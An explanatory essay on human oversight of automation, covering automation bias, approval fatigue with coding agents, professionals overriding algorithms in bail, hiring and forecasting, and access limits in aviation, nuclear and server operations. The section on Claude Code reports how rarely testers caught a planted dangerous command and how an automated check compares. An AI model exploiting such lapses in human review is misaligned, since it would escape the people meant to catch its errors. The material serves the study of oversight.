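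Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, is an often-cited example. As Kahn and colleagues describe it, ice on parts of the plane led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then made choices that put the plane into a stall, meaning its wings lost lift. Stalls were uncommon because automated systems normally prevented them. After the crash, some people worried that pilots relied too much on this protection and were losing the skills to fly without it.

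One crash can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. They also faced many alerts at once, which might have confused even someone with more practice. Automation has made flying safer overall, so some loss of skill may be worth accepting. But an airline that relies on its pilots as a backup can't assume they fly by hand as well as pilots who do it every day.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. They cite research linking heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking, lost skills and over-reliance, and argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them. They also warn of a feedback loop, since developers train models on human feedback and poor supervision could affect that training. This is a position paper,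 and they describe some of the evidence as early. It gives good reason to look for these effects in people who supervise agents, but doesn't estimate their size.

### Too many approvals

A coding agent may ask its user for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, for example before running a command or changing a file. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user is supposed to follow the agent's plan, check which tools it uses and foresee what could go wrong, all while trying to finish her own project. The agent also produces text faster than she can read it. After approving many harmless requests, she may stop paying attention to what she approves, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

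Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of its permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them.

We can't tell from a 97% approval rate whether users were careful or careless. Suppose Claude Code asks permission for 1,000 commands, of which 20 are dangerous. A careful user who rejects all 20, along with ten harmless commands that she doesn't want, approves 97%. Someone who rejects 30 commands at random also approves 97%, but on average catches fewer than one of the dangerous ones.

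The comparison with plans also doesn't settle whether users approve permission prompts by reflex. Users do push back on plans, so they don't approve everything Claude Code shows them. But they have more reasons to reject a plan, because a safe plan can still differ from what they had in mind. Anthropic accepts that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the high approval rate suggests that many users approve by reflex.

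Testing whether people pay attention to permission prompts requires knowing which requests they should reject. Anthropic therefore replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, without letting anything dangerous run. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid professional testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

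This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but part of it may have another cause. Testers who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, so the later prompts may have gone to less careful people. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose files were at risk, though they knew they were being evaluated.

Anthropic ran the same commands through the automated check that it was about to make the default. The check blocked 937 (89%), including all but six of those the testers had caught. If a command had to pass both the check and the tester, 943 (89.6%) would have been stopped. Human review would have added about half a percentage point, and perhaps less if the testers had relaxed because they knew about the automated check.

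These are a developer's figures in support of its own product, and they cover only the catch rate. A check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless, so a full comparison would also have to include how many safe commands the check and the testers each blocked. However, the testers' result doesn't depend on how good the automated check is. They missed most of the commands even though Anthropic had chosen clearly dangerous ones, which is hard to explain without inattention.

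Too many prompts can also lead people to avoid review altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. A company that assumes such a mode is rarely used might overestimate how often a person sees what the agent does.

### Does expertise help?

Parasuraman and Manzey found little support for the idea that choosing more expert reviewers and warning them not to rely too much on the machine would prevent missed errors. In the studies they reviewed, both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

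The Greek teachers were experts at the task too. According to Monash Business School, younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The researchers didn't assign teachers to these groups, so we can't tell whether confidence with technology made teachers defer or was correlated with something else that did.

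Experts also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the mistake.

Expertise can still help, and experts don't always trust machines too much. The radiologists that Agarwal and colleagues studied gave the AI's predictions too little weight. In the experiment with hotel reviews and birds, people improved the AI's results only for the birds, which they were good at identifying. Expertise helps a reviewer recognise an error if she checks the output carefully, but it doesn't ensure that she will.

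### Users, designs and organisations

When a reviewer misses a machine's error, the reviewer may not be the only cause. Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. They also distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

Their example for users is Tesla's Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested it in 2016 and wrote in an email that he had driven past exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He presumably knew more about the system than most customers. Ordinary drivers often learn about new features from software update notes and don't have to pass a test on them.

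Even here, the user is only part of the explanation. The American road safety regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to play a role, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts through a software update, but the regulator opened a new investigation into the update a few months later.

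Kahn and colleagues compare the designs of Airbus and Boeing planes. Airbus planes have hard limits that prevent pilots from making some dangerous manoeuvres. Boeing planes warn the pilot but let the pilot override the limit. Both approaches have good safety records, so giving the pilot more authority doesn't by itself make a plane safer or more dangerous. Kahn and colleagues see more danger in departing from an approach without telling pilots clearly, as Boeing did with MCAS on the 737 Max. American investigators found that pilots had not responded to MCAS as Boeing's safety assessment assumed they would.

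An organisation can also teach people to trust a machine too much. The US Army's Patriot air defence system can identify an incoming aircraft or missile and fire at it automatically, or leave the decision to a person. The Army made automatic operation the default, and critics said its training relied more on rote drills than on judgement. In 2003, Patriot units in Iraq misidentified two friendly aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly fire incidents, the system was set to require human approval, and an operator approved the attack on the wrong target.

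The Navy trained its AEGIS crews to rely more on their own judgement and warned them that parts of the system could fail. The crew of the USS Vincennes still shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

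A few disasters can't show which policy is safer, especially since the two services faced different situations. But the Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake to automation bias, because they acted against correct information from the machine. If an organisation responds to missed errors by telling people to trust the machine less, they could therefore catch more of its errors but also override it more often when it is right.

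## What happens when professionals overrule statistical advice?

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a professional or a formula makes better predictions from the facts about a person, for example about whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of turning facts into a prediction. In the clinical method, a person weighs the facts informally, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. People can supply the facts for either method, since an interviewer's rating of a patient can go into an equation. Meehl's question is whether a person or a fixed procedure should combine the facts once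 they have been gathered.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions, made by formula, were on average about 10% more accurate than clinical predictions, made by human judgment. Depending on the analysis, mechanical predictions were much more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinical predictions in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, neither method was much more accurate than the other.

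Professionals therefore often did as well as the formula. But a formula is usually cheaper to run, so equal accuracy is a reason to use the formula unless a person adds something besides accuracy.

These studies compare a professional with a formula. They don't show what happens when the professional sees the formula's answer and may change it.

### How a formula can beat someone who knows more

Unlike a formula, a professional may judge the same facts differently on different days, and this inconsistency can cancel out the benefit of the professional's extra knowledge.

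An expert can have better information than a formula and still make worse predictions. Suppose a formula predicts students' exam marks with a typical error of 10 points. An admissions tutor has also met the applicants, and her typical error would be 9 points if she used everything she knew perfectly. But her mood and the order in which she reads the files also shift her predictions by a typical 5 points. Independent errors combine as squares, so her overall error is √(9² + 5²), or about 10.3 points, slightly worse than the formula's. To beat the formula, she would need enough extra knowledge to reduce the 9 points to below √(10² − 5²), or about 8.7.

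A formula also gives each fact a fixed weight, which statisticians can set by checking what predicted the outcome in past cases. A person may give a fact more weight because it is vivid or came up in yesterday's case. Irrelevant details also can't affect a formula's result unless someone has included them in it.

People find it hard to leave a statistical prediction alone, even when they have no extra information. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) cite experiments in which people with no such information adjusted sales forecasts. Some seemed to see patterns in random ups and downs. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995), people kept adjusting even though a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

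A formula's rigidity becomes a weakness when the formula lacks a decisive fact. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but he stays home because he has broken his leg. Professionals at work may know many such facts, so laboratory experiments could make their overrides look worse than they are.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a professional overrules statistical advice in a real workplace, the override changes what happens, so researchers can't see what would have happened without it. Laboratory researchers can avoid this problem.

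Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants before their trials, and a judge detains 12 of them. If half of those 12 would have committed a crime, she has prevented at least six crimes, but if none would have, she has jailed 12 people without preventing any. The court's records can't show which happened, because they don't show what the defendants would have done if released.

Comparing these 12 defendants with similar ones whom the judge released doesn't solve the problem. The judge may have detained the 12 for something in their files that the data leave out, such as a threat against a witness. The cases in which people override the advice may be unusual in ways researchers can't see.

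Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show how much it can matter that no one knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They calculated the share of bail judges in one American city who did worse than an algorithm, first assuming that all detained defendants would have behaved well, then that all would have behaved badly. The share ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

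### Adjusting sales forecasts

Sales forecasts largely avoid this problem because a company can compare both the original and the adjusted forecast with its actual sales. The comparison isn't perfect, since a company that forecasts too little may run out of stock and sell less than it could have.

Fildes and colleagues collected 66,068 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. In each company, software predicted the sales of every product for the next month or week. Staff from departments such as marketing, sales and production then met to discuss the forecasts and could change them, for example to account for a planned promotion. The manufacturers changed most of their forecasts, and the retailer changed about one in ten.

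The table shows the size of the error as a percentage of actual sales. The averages leave out the most extreme 2% of cases.

| Adjustment | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
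| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Downward adjustments made the forecasts more accurate for both the retailer and the manufacturers. Upward adjustments doubled the retailer's errors. For the manufacturers, they lowered the median error but raised the average, which suggests that some very large mistakes outweighed many small improvements.

The error measure exaggerates this contrast somewhat. If a forecast is too low, the error can't exceed 100% of actual sales, but if it is too high, there is no limit. Upward adjustments that go wrong therefore count for more in the averages. But upward adjustments also went in the wrong direction more often, which doesn't depend on this measure. In 51% of the cases where the retailer's staff raised a forecast, sales turned out lower than the software had predicted, so tossing a coin would have done about as well. Only 21% of their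 downward adjustments went the wrong way. For the manufacturers, the figures were 34% for upward adjustments and 28% for downward ones.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the study, attributes the pattern to a general bias towards optimism. Someone who has planned a promotion probably hopes it will work, and may raise the forecast on weak evidence. Lowering a forecast means admitting that a product will sell badly, so people may wait until they have a good reason.

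Large adjustments were more likely than small ones to go in the right direction. For example, 74% of the manufacturers' larger upward adjustments did so, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. The researchers take this to mean that people make big changes when they have reliable information and small ones when they have little. They suggest leaving the forecast alone when the information is weak. But people can adjust too much even with good information, and the upward bias in the final forecasts tended to grow with the size of the adjustment.

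The retailer's software also forecast poorly. Simply assuming that each week's sales would match the previous week's would have been more accurate than the software. The staff had plenty of room to improve its forecasts, but their upward adjustments made them worse.

### Stocking a shop

Stocking decisions affect sales much more than forecasts do. If a shop doesn't stock a part, it can't find out how many it would have sold. An experiment can avoid this problem by comparing results with and without the overrides.

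Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, ran an experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override the decisions of a data-driven tool. The overrides significantly reduced profitability overall, although the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature or declining ones.

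A likely reason is that the tool has less sales history to work from when a product is still catching on, while a merchant may know why customers are starting to buy it. An established product has years of sales data, so the merchant has less to add. If this is right, the retailer could keep the valuable overrides by allowing them only for growing products, though it would have to recognise growth before the sales data made it obvious.

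A retailer also can't learn much about rare disasters from average results. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe pricing algorithms that followed competitors' prices without supervision. One priced a textbook at $23 million, and another mistake priced thousands of products at a penny, costing some small vendors up to £100,000. Almost anyone checking these prices would have noticed the mistakes.

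### Hiring against a test

Employers see how well their hires do, but not how well the people they rejected would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that hired workers for a routine service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was a serious problem. The companies paid for training that could last several weeks, but half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

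The companies started using an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the best. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whom they wanted. Because different locations got the test at different times, Hoffman and his co-authors could compare workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer.

This shows that managers with the test did better than managers without it, but not whether their freedom to disregard it helped. To find out, the researchers counted exceptions, in which a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. They divided the number of exceptions by the most the manager could have made with the same applicants.

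Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. If the manager hires one green and one yellow, she has put the yellow applicant ahead of the two unhired greens, which makes two exceptions. She could have made at most six, by hiring both yellows ahead of all three greens, so her exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate in the study was 22%, across about 91,000 hires by 445 managers.

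Hoffman and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes by comparing managers instead of applicants. Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner, even compared with those hired by other managers at the same location. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something important that the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. The finding suggests that managers often overruled the test because of bias or mistaken beliefs.

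The researchers had no data on job offers, which weakens this conclusion. If every green applicant turns down a job and the manager then hires a yellow one, she appears to have overruled the test when she had no choice. Locations where good applicants often refuse jobs may also be unpleasant places to work, so new workers would leave quickly no matter who hired them. Comparing managers at the same location removes much of this problem but not all of it, because applicants can still differ between managers.

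The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that exceptions led to higher output, as they might have if managers had knowingly chosen people who would leave sooner but work better. Bad supervision is also an unlikely explanation, because the managers were recruiters who probably didn't supervise the daily work. A manager may still have hired some excellent yellow applicants, even if she did worse on average than she would have with fewer exceptions.

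### Judges and bail algorithms

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. An algorithm scores each defendant on these risks and recommends detaining those with the highest score for new crime. Sixty-two judges decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

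A judge may rank defendants by risk in the same order as the algorithm but still override it because she accepts less risk, and so detains more of them. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers compared the misconduct of those defendants with that of the 80% the algorithm rated safest.

The judge had detained some of the algorithm's 80%, so their outcomes were missing. To estimate them, the researchers relied on the way judges worked in shifts. Among defendants who came to court at similar times, chance largely determined who got which judge, so the judges dealt with similar groups. If a judge released everyone in such a group, the researchers could see how all of them behaved.

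Few judges released nearly all defendants, but many released a large share. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if the city had released every defendant. They repeated the procedure for defendants below different risk-score cutoffs to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at each release rate.

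On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

The estimates imply that the judges as a group did worse than chance. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, higher than the estimated 14.7% for all defendants. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the 17% they detained would have had a rate of only about 9%. The judges were apparently detaining people who were safer on average than those they released. This is the least certain of the results, because the 14.7% estimate could easily be off by a point. If the true rate was 15.9%, the judges did about as well as chance.

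The comparison with the algorithm is more secure. In a more cautious analysis, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The 90% figure is unchanged in the version of the study that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

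When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, so caring more about preventing violence than about missed court dates probably doesn't explain the judges' results. The judges also don't seem to have accepted more misconduct in order to treat racial groups more equally. About a third of them produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but the judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to be fairer.

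### What good overrides have in common

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, so this wasn't just luck. The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others did. Experience, politics and legal training made no clear difference to whether a judge beat it, although former police officers were less likely to do so.

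To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a group that was more likely to beat the algorithm and a group that was very likely to do worse. Both groups made similar use of the facts that the algorithm also had, such as previous arrests. The researchers then built a model of each group's decisions using only those facts. The better judges outperformed their model, so the other information they used must have helped. The worse judges would have made better decisions by consistently following their own usual pattern, as their model did, than by responding to whatever else they noticed in each case.

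For example, the worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warnings that court staff had added to the file. They also overreacted to other defendants' cases. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, a judge in this group became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, but misconduct did not measurably fall.

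In a survey, the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling. These comparisons are only suggestive, because judges may not describe their own reasons accurately and the researchers could not be sure which group each judge belonged in.

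Forecasters also seem to do better when they know a specific, relevant fact that the software lacks. Experiments that Fildes and colleagues cite suggest that adjusting for an event such as a promotion usually helps if the information about it is reliable and random variation doesn't hide its effect. In medicine, Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

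People may also follow or override advice for reasons that have nothing to do with the case. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright's results are consistent with recommendations making some decisions less risky for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

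Elections can have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, so a judge who overrides the algorithm less often may be protecting herself rather than making better predictions.

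An override is more likely to help if it is based on relevant information that the algorithm lacks and the person weighs that information correctly. But a court can't easily turn this into a rule about who may override. Banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to identify reliably which judges should still be allowed to override.

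## When does limiting human access make a system safer?

A judge who overrides an algorithm's recommendation changes the outcome for one defendant, but a technician who can edit the algorithm may affect every later defendant. The catch rate and the harmful override rate measure how well people review a system's outputs, but not what people can do to the system itself.

Anyone who can change a system can repair it or damage it. Suppose the hospital gives fifty employees the password to DocBot's settings so that someone can always fix it. Any of them could then repair a fault at three in the morning, but could also delete the drug database by mistake during the repair.

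### How many people should have access?

Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance per year of making a damaging mistake, and one person's mistakes have no connection with anyone else's. The chance that *n* people all avoid such a mistake for a year is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

This is 4.9% for 5 people and 39.5% for 50.

Mistakes are rarely independent in practice. If all fifty employees learned the same wrong procedure, the hospital might have fewer years with a mistake but several mistakes in a bad year. Colleagues can also warn each other, or each can assume that someone else has checked. The risk may also come from the number of changes, not the number of people. If the hospital needs 200 changes a year, it may not matter whether five or fifty people make them, unless the fifty have less practice or make unnecessary changes.

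The formula also leaves out repairs. Suppose DocBot breaks down once a year, and each person with access has an independent 50% chance of being able to fix it in time. The chance that nobody can fix it in time is 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>. If a failed repair is as bad as a damaging mistake, the expected number of bad events per year is 0.5<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.01*n*.

| People with access | Failed repairs per year | Damaging mistakes per year | Total |
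|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 50 | Almost 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With these invented figures, giving fifty people access is about as bad as giving it to one, and six is the best number. The first few people make a repair much more likely. After that, each new person hardly improves the chance of a repair but adds as much risk as the first. If a damaging mistake were ten times as bad as a failed repair, the best number would fall to three.

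### Least privilege and zero touch production

Computer security addresses this problem with the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access needed for its task. arc42's *least privilege*, a reference page for software designers, credits the original formulation to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder.

In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues ask engineers to imagine the worst mistake they could make with their access. An engineer typing many commands by hand during an emergency could cause an outage, or make one worse, with a single typo. Barrett and colleagues would limit access even for people they trust, because a trustworthy person can still mistype a command or have a password stolen.

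Under this principle, access can be partial. Someone who restarts servers doesn't need the power to delete the data on them. Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer small, single-purpose tools over an open session in which a person can type any command. If a second person has to approve the action, a small tool also makes it clearer what they are approving.

Google's Zero Touch Prod project limits human access to "production", the live systems that its users depend on. Each change must come from automation, pass a software check first, or be made by a person through an emergency route that keeps a record. Engineers still make many of the decisions, but they no longer work directly on the servers.

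Instead of connecting directly to a server, engineers go through a "safe proxy", a program that sits between them and the server. To shut down a running program, for example, an engineer sends the command to the proxy, which records the request and checks whether the engineer belongs to a group that may make it. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for someone from a second group to approve it. It then runs the command and sends back the result. A proxy can also slow down risky changes, such as by restarting machines gradually, so that an engineer who selects the wrong machines doesn't stop them all at once.

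In the same book, Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. Google engineers explain the estimate in slides from a talk (USENIX, 2019). They set criteria for which outages counted, applied them to a sample of post-mortems (reviews that staff write after something goes wrong), and extended the result to all post-mortems. They also report that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the system.

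The estimate has several weaknesses. Google was assessing its own practice, and the engineers had to judge in hindsight what would have happened. The estimate combines outages that would have been prevented with outages that would only have been milder. The slides describe the 13% as a share of outages "in scope", which may be a smaller group than all outages Google evaluated. Neither source says that the engineers subtracted outages that the new tools might cause or prolong, so the net benefit could be smaller.

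Google acknowledges that the proxies need maintenance, that they can fail, and that an attacker could try to take one over. The rules about who may do what can also contain mistakes. A central route can also spread a bad change very quickly. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a configuration change that engineers expected to be harmless but that disabled YouTube for 13 minutes. It recommends trying every change on a small part of the system first.

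### Turning down the emergency cooling

The operators at Three Mile Island had false information about a valve, and they were able to turn down a safety system that was working. The valve had stuck open, and the reactor was losing cooling water through it. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically started forcing water into the reactor. Within a few minutes, the operators switched off one pump and greatly reduced the flow from the other.

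The operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser, a tank that controlled the pressure of the cooling water, fill up completely. The gauge showed it filling, so they concluded that the system had too much water. In fact, the reactor as a whole was losing water while the level in the tank rose.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded in 1979 that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But the commission also blamed the operators' training, the procedures, the control room's design, and a failure to learn from a similar 1977 incident at an Ohio plant, where operators had also cut back the cooling.

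This doesn't mean the operators should have had no access. After more than two hours, the staff stopped the leak by closing a second valve, which the automatic system had not done. If the pumps had kept running, the staff would have had more time to find the leak.

Soon afterwards, the American nuclear regulator told similar plants to leave emergency cooling on until readings showed that the water in the reactor was safely below its boiling point. Operators could turn the pumps down once they had this evidence that the reactor didn't need them.

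### Two sets of instructions at Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which detects other aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The systems on the two planes coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends, but the pilots still have to carry out the instructions.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The following timeline comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

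| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews about nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev's pilots began their descent |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledged it |
| 22 | TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster |
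| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their descent, but the controller did not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The planes collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

Either set of instructions could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. Both planes descended about 1,110 feet, so the Tupolev would have passed about that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, as the controller's plan assumed. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on an aviation company's blog, quotes the investigators' conclusion that there would also have been no collision if both crews had obeyed TCAS, which required the Tupolev to climb.

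TCAS and the controller were both directing the same planes, and the rules didn't make clear which one pilots should follow. A guide for pilots even described TCAS as a "back-up" to air traffic control. In November 2003, the UN's civil aviation agency changed its rules so that a TCAS instruction to climb or descend takes precedence over a controller's. The change limits the controller's authority only when a second instruction is most dangerous.

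The investigators also found problems unrelated to TCAS. The controller was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance had switched off the visual collision warning on his screen. An assistant, five or six technicians, a system manager and a coordinator for the maintenance work were also in the room, but this didn't mean more people were watching the planes. The assistant wasn't qualified to direct aircraft, and nobody had told the controller what the manager and the coordinator were there to do.

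At the same time, one person who could have helped had too little access. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, got an automatic alarm about the two planes just over two minutes before the collision. Karlsruhe tried to call Zurich eleven times, but the maintenance work had also disabled Zurich's direct phone lines. A working phone would have let Karlsruhe warn the Zurich controller in time to separate the planes.

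### Pulling up before the ground

A fighter pilot who passes out in a steep dive can't respond to a warning. In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the plane's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the plane is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot.

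The system waits until almost the last moment to act, because a pilot may have a good reason to fly low. Its designers put avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing crashes. Pilots can also override it.

By the summer of 2019, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, had counted seven aircraft and eight pilots that the system had saved. Such counts are often weak evidence, since a manufacturer might include cases in which the pilot would have recovered anyway, but some of these cases are easy to judge. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a training flight, and his plane dived towards the ground while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the plane up. A full evaluation would also need to count unnecessary takeovers and crashes that the system failed to prevent.

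The F-16 system needs control for only a few seconds, and the right action is nearly always the same. A driverless car has to handle a much wider range of situations.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless taxis with those of human drivers. It covers trips up to January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, but Waymo employees wrote it.

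The researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of how far people drove in the same areas. They left out motorways because the taxis drove on ordinary streets. Since some streets are more dangerous than others, they gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drove most. They also allowed for injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than this benchmark, and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The second figure is based on only a handful of crashes. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so the study is too small to compare deaths separately. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with a careful, sober driver.

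The study also doesn't show that the cars became safer when Waymo removed its safety drivers, the employees who sat at the wheel during testing. That would require comparing the same cars with and without a safety driver. The results suggest that a well-tested car can be safer than ordinary human driving in these conditions, even though nobody inside can take the wheel. People still have some influence, since passengers can ask the car to pull over and remote staff can respond to its requests for help.

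### When the machine is wrong

The two Boeing 737 Max crashes show how dangerous automatic control can be when it acts on false information. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle at which air met the wing, but MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, used only one at a time. On both flights, a faulty reading indicated that the plane was close to stalling, so MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots pulled it back up, MCAS pushed it down again. In the first crash, the Lion Air crew counteracted MCAS more than twenty times before they lost control.

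The day before, a different crew had flown the same plane with the same fault. They used two switches to cut power to the motor MCAS was controlling, and landed safely. Without those switches, that flight might have crashed too.

Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the same switches to stop MCAS, but did not regain full control. With the motor off, they had to turn a wheel by hand to bring the nose up, and at their speed the forces on the tail made it too hard to turn. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

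Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree. The new version still activates automatically, but only once each time it detects a possible stall, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column.

### Emergency access

A system that restricts human access still needs a way for people to get in and fix unforeseen problems. In October 2021, an engineer's command during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet. According to the company, a bug kept a tool from blocking the command. The outage also disabled the tools engineers would normally have used to repair it remotely, so they had to go to the data centres in person, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. Facebook was offline for about six hours.

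Google engineers can bypass the normal permission checks in an emergency by using "breakglass", a route named after fire alarms behind a pane of glass. Barrett and colleagues explain that changes can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to build a safe tool for every repair. They suggest limiting emergency access in other ways, such as letting the engineer reach only the affected machines or requiring a colleague to approve each command.

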